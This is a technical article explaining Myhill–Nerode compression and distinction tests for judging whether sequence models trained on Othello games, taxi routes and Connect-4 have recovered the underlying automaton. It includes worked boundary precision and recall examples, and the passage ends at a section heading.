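# Myhill–Nerode compression and distinction tests on game-playing sequence models

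## Othello transformers and the automaton behind the game

Myhill–Nerode compression and distinction tests check whether a sequence model, a program trained to predict the next item in a list, has learned the rules of the system that produced its data. For a board game, each list is a record of moves. The compression test takes two lists of moves that lead to the same position and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two lists that lead to different positions and checks whether the model correctly identifies the continuations allowed after one but not the other. Vafa, Chen and colleagues proposed both tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, a 2024 paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They took the idea from automata theory, the branch of computer science that studies machines with a finite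 number of states, and tried it on taxi routes through Manhattan, logic puzzles and the board game Othello.

Othello suits the compression and distinction tests because its rules are short and because, when the tests appeared, there were already two Othello models and a good deal of evidence about what they had learned.

### From board to move list

Two players, Black and White, place discs on an 8×8 board that starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Black moves first. Each move must enclose an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of one or more opposing discs between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* uses the term "outflank" for this. The player then flips every outflanked disc, sometimes along several lines at once. A player must pass if they have no legal move and may not pass otherwise.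 The game ends when neither player can move.

A written record of an Othello game lists the moves but not the colours of the discs. In this example, a letter gives each square's row and a digit gives its column. Black starts on D4 and E5, and White starts on D5 and E4. If Black plays C5, White's disc on D5 is between C5 and E5 and turns black. If White answers on C6, the same disc is on the diagonal between C6 and E4 and turns white again. The record is "C5, C6". It has no entry for D5, which changed colour twice, so a reader has to replay the moves to find its colour.

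Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained neural networks on records of this kind. Each game is a sequence of words, or tokens, from a vocabulary of 60, with one for each square except the central four. A4 is token 4 and H6 is token 58. The networks receive no board, colours or rules, so they would have to learn even that C4 lies below B4 from the games.

It is unclear whether this encoding records passes. A vocabulary of 60 squares has no token for a pass, and *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a later study of one of the same networks, also counts 60 tokens. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, counts 61 for that network and reserves the extra one for passing. But he also gives the games a length of 60, and a game that filled the board after a single pass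 would need 61 entries if the pass were recorded. The training data therefore probably omitted passes, though these descriptions do not settle the matter. Omitting them makes little difference to working out which moves are legal, because the rules leave no choice about passing and a replay of the moves shows when a pass happened. Without pass tokens, two successive entries in the record may belong to the same player.

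### The two models

Li and colleagues trained the same transformer architecture on two sets of games. A transformer is a network that processes a sequence by letting each position use information from earlier positions. This one has 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads (the components that bring in that information), and represents each position as a vector of 512 numbers. Given the moves so far (the prefix), it assigns a probability to each of the 60 squares. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the move that came next in the recorded game.

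The championship model trained on about 112,000 tournament games, a random four-fifths of the 7,605 and 132,921 games taken from two online archives. The synthetic model trained on 20 million computer-generated games of legal but otherwise random moves, with another 3,796,010 held back for validation. Any difference in how the two models behave could come from the type of game or from the number of games, which was nearly 180 times larger for the synthetic model.

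Li and colleagues write that they sampled the random games uniformly from the leaves of the game tree, so that every complete game was equally likely, but Nanda describes a uniform choice among the legal moves at each turn. The first method favours moves with more possible continuations. Neither method takes winning into account, whereas tournament players avoid most legal moves most of the time. Training on championship games therefore rewards a model for predicting what a strong player would do, and it rewards legal predictions only because strong players follow the rules.

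Li and colleagues tested whether a network could do well by memorizing games. They generated another 20 million training games that excluded C5, one of the four opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The network trained on these games still hardly ever picked an illegal move on the ordinary validation games. Li and colleagues note that some boards in the validation games may have come up in training through a different order of moves. However, the network is never shown a board, and it had not been trained on the move sequences that began with C5.

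### Two older checks

Next-move legality is the simpler of the two measures that Li and colleagues used. At each step of each validation game, they gave the model the moves so far and checked whether its top-ranked next move was legal. The score is the share of positions in which it was. Vafa and colleagues call this the next-token test. Both models did far better on it than an untrained network. Because the test considers only the top-ranked move, a model could score perfectly while assigning almost no probability to most of the legal moves, or a fair amount to illegal ones.

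The other check uses a board probe, a small classifier that predicts whether a square is empty, black or white from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. Li and colleagues trained the probe on four-fifths of the pairs of activations and true square contents and scored it on the rest. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, misclassified over 20% of squares at every layer of both models. A probe with one hidden layer did much better, with an error as low as 1.7% on the synthetic model. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe never got below 25% error, so most of the information came from training.

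Nanda later found that a linear probe also works well on the synthetic model if each disc is labeled as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The network plays both sides, and its activations encode discs relative to the current player, so the encoding of a black or white disc reverses with every turn.

Nanda describes two doubts that remain even when probes are accurate. A powerful enough probe might compute the board from the moves by itself, and the network might carry the information without using it. The comparison with random weights addresses the first doubt. To address the second, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test cases from reachable positions, they counted an average of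 0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 when they left the activations alone. This is good evidence that the network uses something like a board when it picks a move. However, the experiment covers only the next move and does not test whether two move sequences that reach the same position lead the model to the same predictions about the rest of the game.

### Othello as a finite automaton

Vafa and colleagues study the rest of the game by starting from a formal description of its rules. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states and a rule that gives exactly one next state for each state and input symbol. The standard definition of a DFA has five parts, and each corresponds to something in Othello.

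| Part | Meaning | In Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Q | the states | every combination of board and side to move, plus one reject state |
| Σ | the input symbols | the 60 playable squares |
| δ | the transition rule | place the disc, flip, change sides (or not, after a forced pass); an illegal move leads to the reject state |
| q₀ | the start state | the four central discs, Black to move |
| F | the accepting states | every state except the reject state |

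The game's automaton has at most 2 × 2⁴ × 3⁶⁰ states, or about 1.4 × 10³⁰, because sixty squares can be empty, black or white, the four central squares can only be black or white, and either side may be next to move. Legal play reaches far fewer. A short program can compute the next state whenever a test needs it, so there is no need to list them all.

The side to move belongs in the state because of passes. Without them the number of discs would give it away: an even number would always mean Black. After one pass the count points to the wrong player. Nothing else from the past matters, since no rule in Othello refers to earlier positions. (Chess is less tidy: a player may not castle once the king has moved, even if it has gone back to its square.)

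This automaton accepts every legal sequence of moves, finished or not, including the empty sequence, though it could have been defined to accept only finished games. A sequence that reaches the reject state stays there, so a sequence is accepted exactly when each of its moves was legal when it was played. The set of all accepted sequences is called the language of the automaton, written L.

### Myhill–Nerode equivalence

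So far the states came from knowledge of the game: somebody looked at Othello and saw that board and side to move were enough. Myhill–Nerode equivalence gets at states from the sequences alone. Call a sequence of moves that follows a prefix a suffix. Two prefixes s₁ and s₂ are equivalent if exactly the same suffixes are legal after both. In symbols, for every suffix x,

s₁x ∈ L if and only if s₂x ∈ L.

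In the prefixes "C5, C6, D6" and "D6, C6, C5", Black plays the same two squares in opposite orders, with the same White move in between. Both prefixes lead to the same board with White to move. White's only legal moves are then C4 and E6, and all later legal continuations also match, so the two prefixes are equivalent. Game players call such a pair a transposition.

Equivalence sorts all possible sequences into classes. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, some DFA accepts a language if and only if the number of classes is finite, and the smallest such DFA has exactly one state per class. The theorem is named after Myhill, who published a technical report on finite automata in 1957, and Nerode, who published *Linear automaton transformations* in 1958.

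If two prefixes lead a DFA to the same state, the DFA must treat every suffix the same way after both, so prefixes from different classes need different states. A DFA therefore needs at least as many states as there are classes. Using the classes themselves as states achieves this minimum, and the transitions are well defined because equivalent prefixes stay equivalent when the same move follows both. The resulting minimal automaton is unique except for the names of its states. For any two different states in it, some suffix is legal from one and illegal from the other.

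For Othello, the first half of the theorem gives nothing new, because no game has more than 60 moves and the number of legal sequences is therefore finite. The second half shows that the automaton in the table is not quite minimal. Two finished games can end on very different boards, but no move is legal after either, so the minimal automaton merges them. It would also merge a board with its colour-reversed copy when the other player is on move, because the tokens do not name colours. Legality depends on which discs are "mine" and which are "theirs", the same terms in which Nanda's probe reads the synthetic model. The usual practice is to treat board and side to move as the state. The same board with the same player on move always has the same legal future, but some different boards, mostly near the end of the game, have no suffix that separates them.

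Vafa and colleagues ask how to tell whether a trained model has recovered the automaton that generated its training data. They count the automaton as recovered only if, for every state and every prefix that leads to it, the model can generate exactly the suffixes that are legal from that state. A trained network gives every move some probability, so in practice a suffix counts as one the model can generate if each of its moves gets more than some small minimum probability. The definition refers only to the model's outputs, so it applies to any sequence model, whether or not anyone can read its activations.

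Vafa and colleagues also prove that recovery is equivalent to exact next-token prediction, in which the model gives positive probability to all the legal next moves, and to no others, after every legal prefix. Recovery implies exact next-token prediction because a single move is a suffix of length one. The converse holds because a longer suffix is legal exactly when each of its moves is legal in turn, so a model that is right about every move is right about the whole suffix. This is why next-move legality looked like a sensible measure of whether a model had learned the game. However, the proof requires the model to be right about every move after every prefix. The usual check tests one move per position on a sample of games, and Vafa and colleagues show that a model can score almost perfectly on it while holding no information about the board.

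## The boundary between two game states

Recovery, the exact match between the suffixes that a model can generate and those that are legal, amounts to an equation between two sets. Let L(q) be the set of non-empty suffixes that are legal from state q. Let m(a | s) be the probability that the model gives to move a after prefix s, and let Lᵐ(s) be the set of non-empty suffixes that the model can generate after s. A suffix belongs to Lᵐ(s) if each of its moves has a positive probability at the point where it comes up. The model recovers the automaton if

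Lᵐ(s) = L(q) for every state q other than the reject state and every prefix s that leads to q.

Two prefixes that lead to the same state must have the same set Lᵐ, and the compression test checks whether they do. If the prefixes lead to states with different legal futures, their sets must differ, which is what the distinction test checks.

### Recovery and exact prediction

In the same notation, exact next-token prediction requires that, for every legal prefix s leading to a state q and every move a,

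m(a | s) > 0 if and only if a is legal from q.

Vafa and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to recovery. It covers illegal suffixes of any length because the moves before the first illegal one form a legal sequence, so exactness still applies there and the model gives the illegal move a probability of zero. The model's predictions after that move make no difference.

Recovery rules out both allowing illegal moves and excluding legal ones. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, set a lower standard for their chess models. They call a model sound if the move it picks, for instance its top-ranked move, is legal after every legal prefix that has a continuation. A sound model is also complete if it can produce every legal sequence. They aim only for soundness because they read a 1967 result by Gold as showing that no learner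 can get a sound and complete model from samples, even for languages that a finite automaton can describe. Gold's result is about learners that must handle a whole class of languages, so it does not rule out a network that happens to recover Othello. Next-move legality in effect estimates soundness on a sample of prefixes and does not measure completeness.

### Why nearly exact prediction gives no guarantee

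A mistake about one move affects every suffix that passes through it. Suppose an Othello model gives C5 zero probability as an opening move and is otherwise perfect. It is wrong about one square in one position, and its top-ranked move is always legal. But it cannot generate any game that opens with C5, which is a quarter of the game tree. The same mistake on the last move of a full game would rule out only one sequence. The percentage of correct predictions does not show where the mistakes fall.

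This problem could come from counting only top-ranked moves. Researchers who train networks on small artificial languages have long used a stricter check, in which the network must correctly predict which symbols can follow every prefix. But *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) shows by construction that a network can score almost perfectly on this check without having learned anything about the rule that matters.

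The construction starts with any rule A that accepts some strings of N bits and rejects others, and builds a language of strings one bit longer. The first N bits can be anything. The last bit can always be 1, but it can be 0 only if the first N bits satisfy A. Each prefix gets three yes-or-no labels: whether 0 can come next, whether 1 can come next, and whether the string is complete. With N = 60, a full string has 62 prefixes, counting the empty one and the string itself, and therefore 186 labels. The length of the prefix determines 185 of them, and the remaining one, whether 0 can follow the first 60 bits, depends on A.

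A model that ignores A therefore gets at least 99.4% of the labels right on every string. If it always ranks 1 first and stops after 61 bits, it never makes an illegal move. Bhattamishra and colleagues also use the construction to prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every rule A of this kind that a modest-sized automaton can compute, even when the training data includes all the labels.

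A complete check would still find every error. Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, prove that two different minimal automata always disagree on at least one label for some string in the target language. The difficulty is finding that string. They trained small transformers on artificial languages, such as balanced brackets and bit strings with an odd number of 1s, and reconstructed an automaton from the symbols each network allowed. Some of the networks were imperfect, although every string they had generated was valid. The reconstructed automata disagreed with the true ones in a few places about which symbols could come next, and the researchers used these disagreements to find strings that the networks got wrong. Longer training removed the errors, so the experiment gives no reason to think that such errors are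 permanent, but it does show that a sample of output can miss them.

### Cumulative Connect-4

Vafa and colleagues make the same point with a game that needs no cryptography. Cumulative Connect-4 has seven columns, each with room for n discs. Two players take turns dropping a disc into any column that is not full until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A game is a list of 7n column numbers. The state is the number of discs in each column, because the colours don't affect which moves are legal.

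Now take a model that gives each column a probability of 1/7 after every prefix. It has no information about the board, since its output never changes. But all seven columns are legal whenever none of them is full. Each column can hold anything from 0 to n discs, so there are (n + 1)⁷ states, and n⁷ of them have no full column. With n = 1,000 the share is

(1000 / 1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%.

The model therefore makes no mistake about any of the seven moves in more than 99% of states. On a board with the usual six rows, the share would be (6/7)⁷, or about 34%. The same model does better on the taller board only because taller columns make the question easier.

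These percentages count every state once, but a test on recorded games uses the positions that come up in play. If players always filled one column before starting the next, all seven columns would be legal for the first seventh of the game, six for the next seventh, and so on down to one. A column picked at random would be legal 4/7 of the time, or about 57%, however tall the board was. A next-move legality score therefore depends on the choice of test positions as well as on the model.

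Suffixes long enough to fill a column reveal the uniform model's mistakes. If every column on two boards has fewer than k discs, the same sequences are legal on both for at least the next n − k moves. With n = 1,000, two boards with fewer than 500 discs in each column allow the same sequences for at least the next 500 moves. A test of only the next move therefore cannot show whether a model has confused the two boards.

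### Interior and boundary

Vafa and colleagues divide the suffixes that are legal from a state according to whether they separate it from another state. The Myhill–Nerode interior of two states q₁ and q₂ is the set of suffixes that are legal from both:

MNI(q₁, q₂) = L(q₁) ∩ L(q₂).

A model that confuses q₁ with q₂ makes no error on a suffix in the interior. The Myhill–Nerode boundary from q₁ to q₂ contains the suffixes that are legal from q₁ and become illegal from q₂ only at their last move:

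MNB(q₁, q₂) = { a₁…aₖ ∈ L(q₁) ∖ L(q₂) : a₁…aⱼ ∈ MNI(q₁, q₂) for every j from 1 to k − 1 }.

The sign ∖ means "but not in". The condition after the colon makes the suffixes minimal, because once a suffix separates two states, any legal continuation of it also separates them and adds no new information. Every suffix in L(q₁) ∖ L(q₂) begins with exactly one member of the boundary, which ends with the first move that is illegal from q₂.

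Vafa and colleagues compare two Connect-4 boards that have the same legal next moves. The shortest suffix in the boundary between the boards has 4 moves and the longest has 30. The paper puts the number of suffixes of length 29 in the interior at about 8.8 × 10²⁷, but this must be a mistake, because seven columns allow only 7²⁹ (about 3.2 × 10²⁴) sequences of that length. Whatever the exact number, many long sequences fail to separate the two boards, while a well-chosen sequence of four moves does.

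### Precision and recall

A model's boundary for prefixes s₁ and s₂, MNBᵐ(s₁, s₂), is defined in the same way, with Lᵐ(s₁) and Lᵐ(s₂) in place of L(q₁) and L(q₂). It contains the shortest suffixes that the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂. As before, a trained network accepts a suffix if it gives each move in the suffix a probability above a small threshold ε.

Two fractions compare the model's boundary with the true one. In both, s₁ leads to q₁ and s₂ leads to q₂. Boundary recall is the share of the true boundary that the model also treats as separating the two prefixes:

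recall = |MNB(q₁, q₂) ∩ (Lᵐ(s₁) ∖ Lᵐ(s₂))| / |MNB(q₁, q₂)|.

Boundary precision is the share of the model's boundary that really separates the two states:

precision = |MNBᵐ(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L(q₁) ∖ L(q₂))| / |MNBᵐ(s₁, s₂)|.

The vertical bars give the number of suffixes in a set. The denominator of recall excludes interior suffixes, so a pair of states with a large interior is no easier than any other. The uniform Connect-4 model accepts every suffix after every prefix, so Lᵐ(s₁) ∖ Lᵐ(s₂) is empty. Its recall is therefore 0 for any two states with a boundary between them, including pairs on which it predicts all the legal next moves correctly.

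Recall is the fraction of suffixes in the true boundary that the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂, however early the rejection comes. Precision is the fraction of suffixes in the model's boundary that truly separate the states. Neither formula compares the two boundaries directly, so a model that rejects a suffix too early can still have full recall, but its precision falls.

### A game with two columns

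We can write out all the sets for a smaller version of the game with two columns of height 3. A state gives the number of discs in each column. The prefix "1, 1" leads to q₁ = (2, 0), and the prefix "1, 2" leads to q₂ = (1, 1). The remaining capacities, or the number of discs each column can still hold, are (1, 3) in q₁ and (2, 2) in q₂. Both columns are legal in both states, so the next move alone cannot separate them.

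From q₁ a suffix may contain at most one 1 and three 2s. From q₂ it may contain at most two of each. The interior consists of the suffixes that stay within both limits, with at most one 1 and two 2s:

MNI(q₁, q₂) = {1, 2, 12, 21, 22, 122, 212, 221}.

To leave the interior while remaining legal from q₁, a suffix needs a third 2. It may contain one 1 before that, or none. The boundary is therefore

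MNB(q₁, q₂) = {222, 1222, 2122, 2212}.

The suffix 2221 is also legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂, but it is not minimal, because 222 has already separated the states. In the other direction, a suffix must be legal from q₂ and exceed the capacities of q₁, which takes a second 1. Up to two 2s can come before it:

MNB(q₂, q₁) = {11, 121, 211, 1221, 2121, 2211}.

This boundary has six members, and its shortest suffix has two moves instead of three.

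A model might identify the state after the first prefix correctly but mistake the state after the second for (0, 2), where the remaining capacities are (3, 1). After the second prefix, it would then reject any suffix with two 2s, including all four members of the true boundary. Since it would accept all four after the first prefix, its recall from q₁ to q₂ would be 4/4.

But the model rejects these suffixes too early. Its own boundary is {22, 122, 212}, because the second 2 is already illegal in its version of the second state. All three of those suffixes are in the true interior, so they are legal from both states and don't distinguish them. Precision is therefore 0/3. A test that reported only recall would give this model a perfect score even though it has one of the two boards wrong.

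The same model's scores change when the order of the two states is reversed. It correctly accepts 11, 121 and 211 after the second prefix and rejects them after the first. These three sequences make up the model's boundary in this direction, and all of them separate the states, so precision is 3/3. The true boundary has three other members, which the model wrongly rejects after the second prefix because they contain two 2s, so recall is 3/6.

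A model that treats the two states as the same accepts the same suffixes after both prefixes. No suffix in the true boundary separates the prefixes for this model, so its recall is 0/4 in one direction and 0/6 in the other. Its own boundary is empty, so its precision is 0/0. Vafa and colleagues set precision to 1 when a model's boundary is correctly empty, as it should be for two prefixes that reach the same state. That convention does not apply here because the states are different, so the boundary should not be empty.

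A model that counts the discs correctly can also score zero if it has learned that each column holds four. Such a model gives q₁ the capacities (2, 4) and q₂ the capacities (3, 3). From q₁ to q₂, it separates the prefixes only at the fourth 2, so it misses all four members of the true boundary. Its own boundary has 15 suffixes, all illegal from q₁ under the real rules. Recall and precision are therefore both 0, and they are also 0 from q₂ to q₁.

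| Model | Recall, q₁ to q₂ | Precision, q₁ to q₂ | Recall, q₂ to q₁ | Precision, q₂ to q₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules exactly | 4/4 | 4/4 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| Mistakes q₂ for (0, 2) | 4/4 | 0/3 | 3/6 | 3/3 |
| Pools q₁ and q₂ | 0/4 | 0/0 | 0/6 | 0/0 |
| Counts correctly, with columns of height 4 | 0/4 | 0/15 | 0/6 | 0/20 |

All four models correctly allow both columns as the next move after either prefix, so each would score 100% on next-move legality at these two positions. The boundary scores distinguish the models but do not rank them by how much information each has about the board. The model with the wrong column height can distinguish q₁ from q₂ and the pooling model cannot, yet both have zero recall. This is possible because precision and recall measure agreement about which sequences are legal, and a single error about the rules can eliminate that agreement everywhere.

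### A boundary has a direction

The two boundaries between a pair of states can differ in size, as they do between (2, 0) and (1, 1), and one of them can be empty. In the same small game, (1, 0) has remaining capacities (2, 3) and (1, 1) has (2, 2). Any sequence of moves legal from (1, 1) is also legal from (1, 0), which has room for one more disc in its second column, so the boundary from (1, 1) to (1, 0) is empty. The boundary from (1, 0) to (1, 1) has ten members, all ending in a third 2.

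By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two different states of a minimal automaton, some suffix is legal from one but not the other. The theorem does not determine which state, so the boundary can be empty in one direction. If the tester chooses that direction, boundary recall is 0/0, which is undefined.

In Connect-4, choosing prefixes of equal length avoids the problem of an empty boundary. Two boards with the same number of discs have the same total room left, so if they differ, each has more room than the other in at least one column. Equal length is not enough in Othello, because one game can end with squares still empty when neither player can move, while another continues after the same number of moves. No suffix is legal from the finished position, so the boundary from it to the unfinished one is empty. In the opposite direction, every legal next move is a boundary suffix of length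 one.

### Shared legal moves in trained networks

The pooling model is hypothetical, but trained networks do tend to treat states with the same legal next moves alike. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training sequence models further on small artificial datasets. For Othello, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the model on a few examples, and looked at how it labelled other move sequences. A model that organizes games by board should give the same label to sequences that reach the same board, and should often give different labels to sequences that reach different boards. They found that the models generalized according to the set of legal next moves rather than the board. Because the test measures what a network does after further training, it does not show that the original network confuses boards with the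 same legal next moves when it predicts moves.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a milder form of the same grouping inside a taxi model that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random routes through Manhattan. Here the states include the taxi's current intersection, and the moves are compass directions. The researchers sorted 4,516 intersections into 104 groups by their legal turns. For 91% of the intersections, the network's internal representation was closer in direction to the average of its own group than to that of any other.

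A simple classifier could still identify nearly all of these intersections from the network's activations, so the network had not fully merged them. When it mistook one intersection for another, the two often had the same legal turns, and its next move was still legal. Beckmann and colleagues found that the network could then use its record of earlier positions to correct the mistake. In the more serious cases, the wrong intersection typically shared only about a third of its legal turns with the true one, and the network was more likely to choose an illegal turn.

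Longer suffixes exposed errors in the same taxi model that one-move suffixes missed. Vafa and colleagues took pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. The true boundary between such routes is empty, so any suffix that separated them was an error by the model. The model's precision was 100% when they tested only one-move suffixes, but 50% when they tested the full range of suffix lengths.

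## The compression test: same board, different move orders

Different sequences of Othello moves can lead to the same board, just as different taxi routes can lead to the same place. Othello players name a square by its column (a to h) and then its row (1 to 8), whereas the earlier examples with C5 and C6 put the row first. Black starts with discs on d5 and e4, and White starts with discs on d4 and e5.

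In this notation, the following two prefixes are a transposition:

f5 d6 c3 d3 c4

f5 d6 c4 d3 c3

Black plays c3 and c4 in opposite orders, with White's d3 in between. Each move flips exactly one disc.

| Move | First order | Disc flipped | Second order | Disc flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Black | f5 | e5 | f5 | e5 |
| 2, White | d6 | d5 | d6 | d5 |
| 3, Black | c3 | d4 | c4 | d4 |
| 4, White | d3 | d4 | d3 | d4 |
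| 5, Black | c4 | d4 | c3 | d4 |

The disc on d4 changes colour three times in both orders, but Black's two captures of it are swapped. In the first order, Black captures it on the diagonal between c3 and e5, White takes it back, and Black captures it again on the row between c4 and e4. In the second order, Black uses the row first and the diagonal second. Both orders end with black discs on c3, c4, d4, e4, e5 and f5, white discs on d3, d5 and d6, and White to move.

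White then has six legal moves: b3 (which flips c3 and c4), b5 (c4), f3 (e4), f4 (e5), g5 (e5 and f5) and g6 (e4 and f5). A model that has recovered the game must allow exactly these six moves after both prefixes, and exactly the legal moves at every later turn.

Suppose a model gets the first order right but misses the last capture in the second, so it treats d4 as white. On that wrong board, White could play any of the six legal moves, and also b2, b4 and f6, so the model's top-ranked move could easily be legal after both prefixes. But after any of those six moves, Black can play d2 on the real board, because d3 is then a white disc between d2 and the black disc on d4. On the wrong board, d2 is illegal because d3 through d6 are all white and d7 is empty. The suffix "f3 d2" is therefore enough to reveal the mistake.

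### From random games to a score

Vafa and colleagues look for such suffixes by sampling. Their procedure for Othello has five steps:

1. Simulate 1,000 random games and collect the boards that come up.
2. Pick a board at random from those that at least two different games visited, and take two different prefixes, s₁ and s₂, that lead to it.
3. Sample 30 continuations from the model after s₁, each running to the end of the game and using only moves to which the model gives a probability above ε = 0.01.
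4. Put the same 30 continuations after s₂ and check whether the model still gives every move a probability above ε.
5. Score the case 1 if every move passes and 0 if any move fails.

They run the test 1,000 times, and the average score is the model's compression precision.

The two prefixes lead to the same state, so the true boundary between them is empty, and any suffix that separates them for the model is an error. One failed move is therefore enough for a score of 0, and boundary precision is zero however many such suffixes the model has. Boundary recall is undefined here, so the compression test does not use it.

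Vafa and colleagues describe step 2 in terms of boards, without mentioning which player moves next. Two prefixes that reach the same board have the same length, since each move adds one disc, but the player to move could differ if one prefix contains more passes. Even a perfect model could fail on such a pair. Such pairs should almost never occur, because random games share boards only near the start. Players can make the first eight moves in 390,216 ways and the first ten in about 24.6 million, while 1,000 games form only 499,500 pairs. Most shared boards will therefore come from the first seven or eight moves, when passes are extremely rare, and the continuations will have a little over 50 moves.

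Most games that share a board this early opened with the same moves in the same order. A pair of identical prefixes would pass the test automatically. Vafa and colleagues require the two sequences to differ. The championship model's score of 0.00 is consistent with that requirement, since even a few identical pairs in every hundred would have raised it.

In the taxi test, Vafa and colleagues use a prefix only if the model gives each of its moves a probability above ε. They do not repeat this rule in their account of the Othello test, so it is less clear how that test treats improbable prefixes. The rule could matter for the championship model, because random games include openings that tournament players avoid. Without it, the test would include some prefixes that the model gives a very low probability and that appeared rarely or never in its training data.

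Beckmann and colleagues reran the taxi version on the model trained on random walks, using the original code. Of 2,500 attempts, 1,936 produced a scored pair, as expected if the code discards some prefixes. The score was 0.524, close to the original 0.50.

### How small errors add up

A case with 30 suffixes of 50 moves involves 1,500 checks, and the model has to pass all of them. Call a check a mismatch if the model gives the move a probability above ε after s₁ but not after s₂. If each check has the same chance p of a mismatch, independently of the others, the chance of passing the whole case is

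(1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰.

The following figures illustrate the formula and are not measurements of any model.

| Mismatch rate | Average mismatches per case | Share of cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 7.5 | 0.0005 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.86 |

A model that gives the same answer for both move orders on 99.5% of the moves checked would fail nearly every case, and even 99.9% agreement would give a score of only 0.22. To pass half the cases, a model could have at most about one mismatch per 2,200 moves checked. The synthetic model's score of 0.98 would require about one in 74,000.

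Next-move legality rates cannot be used in place of p. Li and colleagues found that the top-ranked move was illegal in 0.01% of positions for the synthetic model and 5.17% for the championship model. Those rates cover only the top-ranked move after a single prefix, whereas a mismatch can involve any sampled move, legal or not, and depends on two prefixes. A model can rank an illegal move first after both prefixes without causing a mismatch. It can also rank a legal move first after both and still cause a mismatch by giving another legal move a probability of 2% after one prefix and 0.5% after the other.

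### Mismatches come in clusters

The formula assumes that mismatches are independent, but they probably aren't. All 30 suffixes in a case start from the same two prefixes. In the f5 d6 example, White has only six legal moves, so a good model's 30 suffixes repeat the same few checks on their first move. A mistake about the board also affects many suffixes at once. For example, the mistake about d4 affects every suffix in which Black answers with d2.

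The test is easier to pass at a given average mismatch rate when the mismatches are clustered in a few cases. Suppose one case in ten has a mismatch rate of 1 in 20 and the other nine have no mismatches. The average is still 1 in 200, but at least 90% of cases pass, compared with 0.05% if the mismatches were spread evenly.

The taxi results show this kind of clustering. Vafa and colleagues varied the number of sampled suffixes for the model trained on shortest paths, and its compression precision was 0.14 with 10 suffixes, 0.12 with 20 and 0.10 with 30, with standard errors of 0.03 to 0.04. If each batch of ten had an independent 14% chance of passing, all three would pass only 0.3% of the time (0.14³). The observed 10% suggests that most pairs fail within the first few samples and the rest pass nearly every time.

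For the same model, compression precision was also lower at intersections with more two-way streets. Vafa and colleagues do not explain this, but more exits mean more moves on which the model can be inconsistent.

Mismatch rates may also vary during a game. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) reports that a GPT model trained on real games and tested on random legal ones made a smaller share of legal predictions as the sequences got longer. This variation barely affects the formula as long as the checks are independent and mismatches are rare, because the chance of passing then depends almost entirely on the average mismatch rate across the suffix.

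The pass rates in the table are therefore best read as low estimates. The score depends on how many cases contain a mismatch, not on how many mismatches each case has. A model that fails 90% of cases could have one bad move in each failed case, or hundreds.

### Longer suffixes

Vafa and colleagues found that the random-walk taxi model's score dropped from 1.00 to 0.50 when they used full suffixes instead of one-move suffixes. The longer suffixes may reach moves on which the model treats the two prefixes differently. They may also lower the score by adding more checks, each of which could produce a mismatch.

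Longer suffixes require more checks, which alone could account for most of the drop from 1.00 to 0.50. If full suffixes had 80 moves and the mismatch rate per move were constant, a score of 0.50 would correspond to 0.99 with one-move suffixes. The drop therefore does not by itself show that the model becomes less consistent further ahead.

Beckmann and colleagues separated the two effects better by changing only the taxi's destination. They took 60 pairs of 12-move routes, where the two routes in each pair ended at the same intersection, and tested each pair with a destination in each of seven distance bands. More distant destinations required longer continuations, while the prefix moves stayed the same.

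| Distance to destination (moves) | Median continuation (moves) | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 5–11 | 43 | 0.10 | 1.000 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.817 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

Most of the decline comes after the continuations have nearly stopped getting longer. Their median length rises from 72 to 85 moves between the fourth band and the last, which would lower the score from 0.817 to about 0.79 if the mismatch rate stayed constant. The score actually falls to 0.167, and illegal moves become 34 times as common. The score therefore falls mainly because the model makes more errors per move when the destination is far away.

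The last band gives another sign of clustering, since ten of the 60 pairs passed. If every illegal move were a mismatch and the mismatches were independent, a pair would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing 30 continuations of 85 moves. Either the illegal moves were concentrated in the other pairs, or the model often accepted the same illegal move after both prefixes.

The effect of distance does not carry over directly to Othello, which has no destination and at most 60 moves. The shared boards come from the opening, so their continuations are also similar in length. Vafa and colleagues report the effects of suffix length and sample count only for taxi models, so it is unknown how much either affects the Othello scores.

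Taxi models trained in other ways have scored higher than 0.50, but the scores may not be comparable. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports 0.71 for a model trained on the same random walks to predict its own next internal state as well as the next move. All the models in that comparison scored 100% on next-move legality. Beckmann and colleagues later ran the original test code on a released model trained with the same method and measured 0.556. The difference could come from the model version or how each group ran the test.

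### What 30 suffixes can miss

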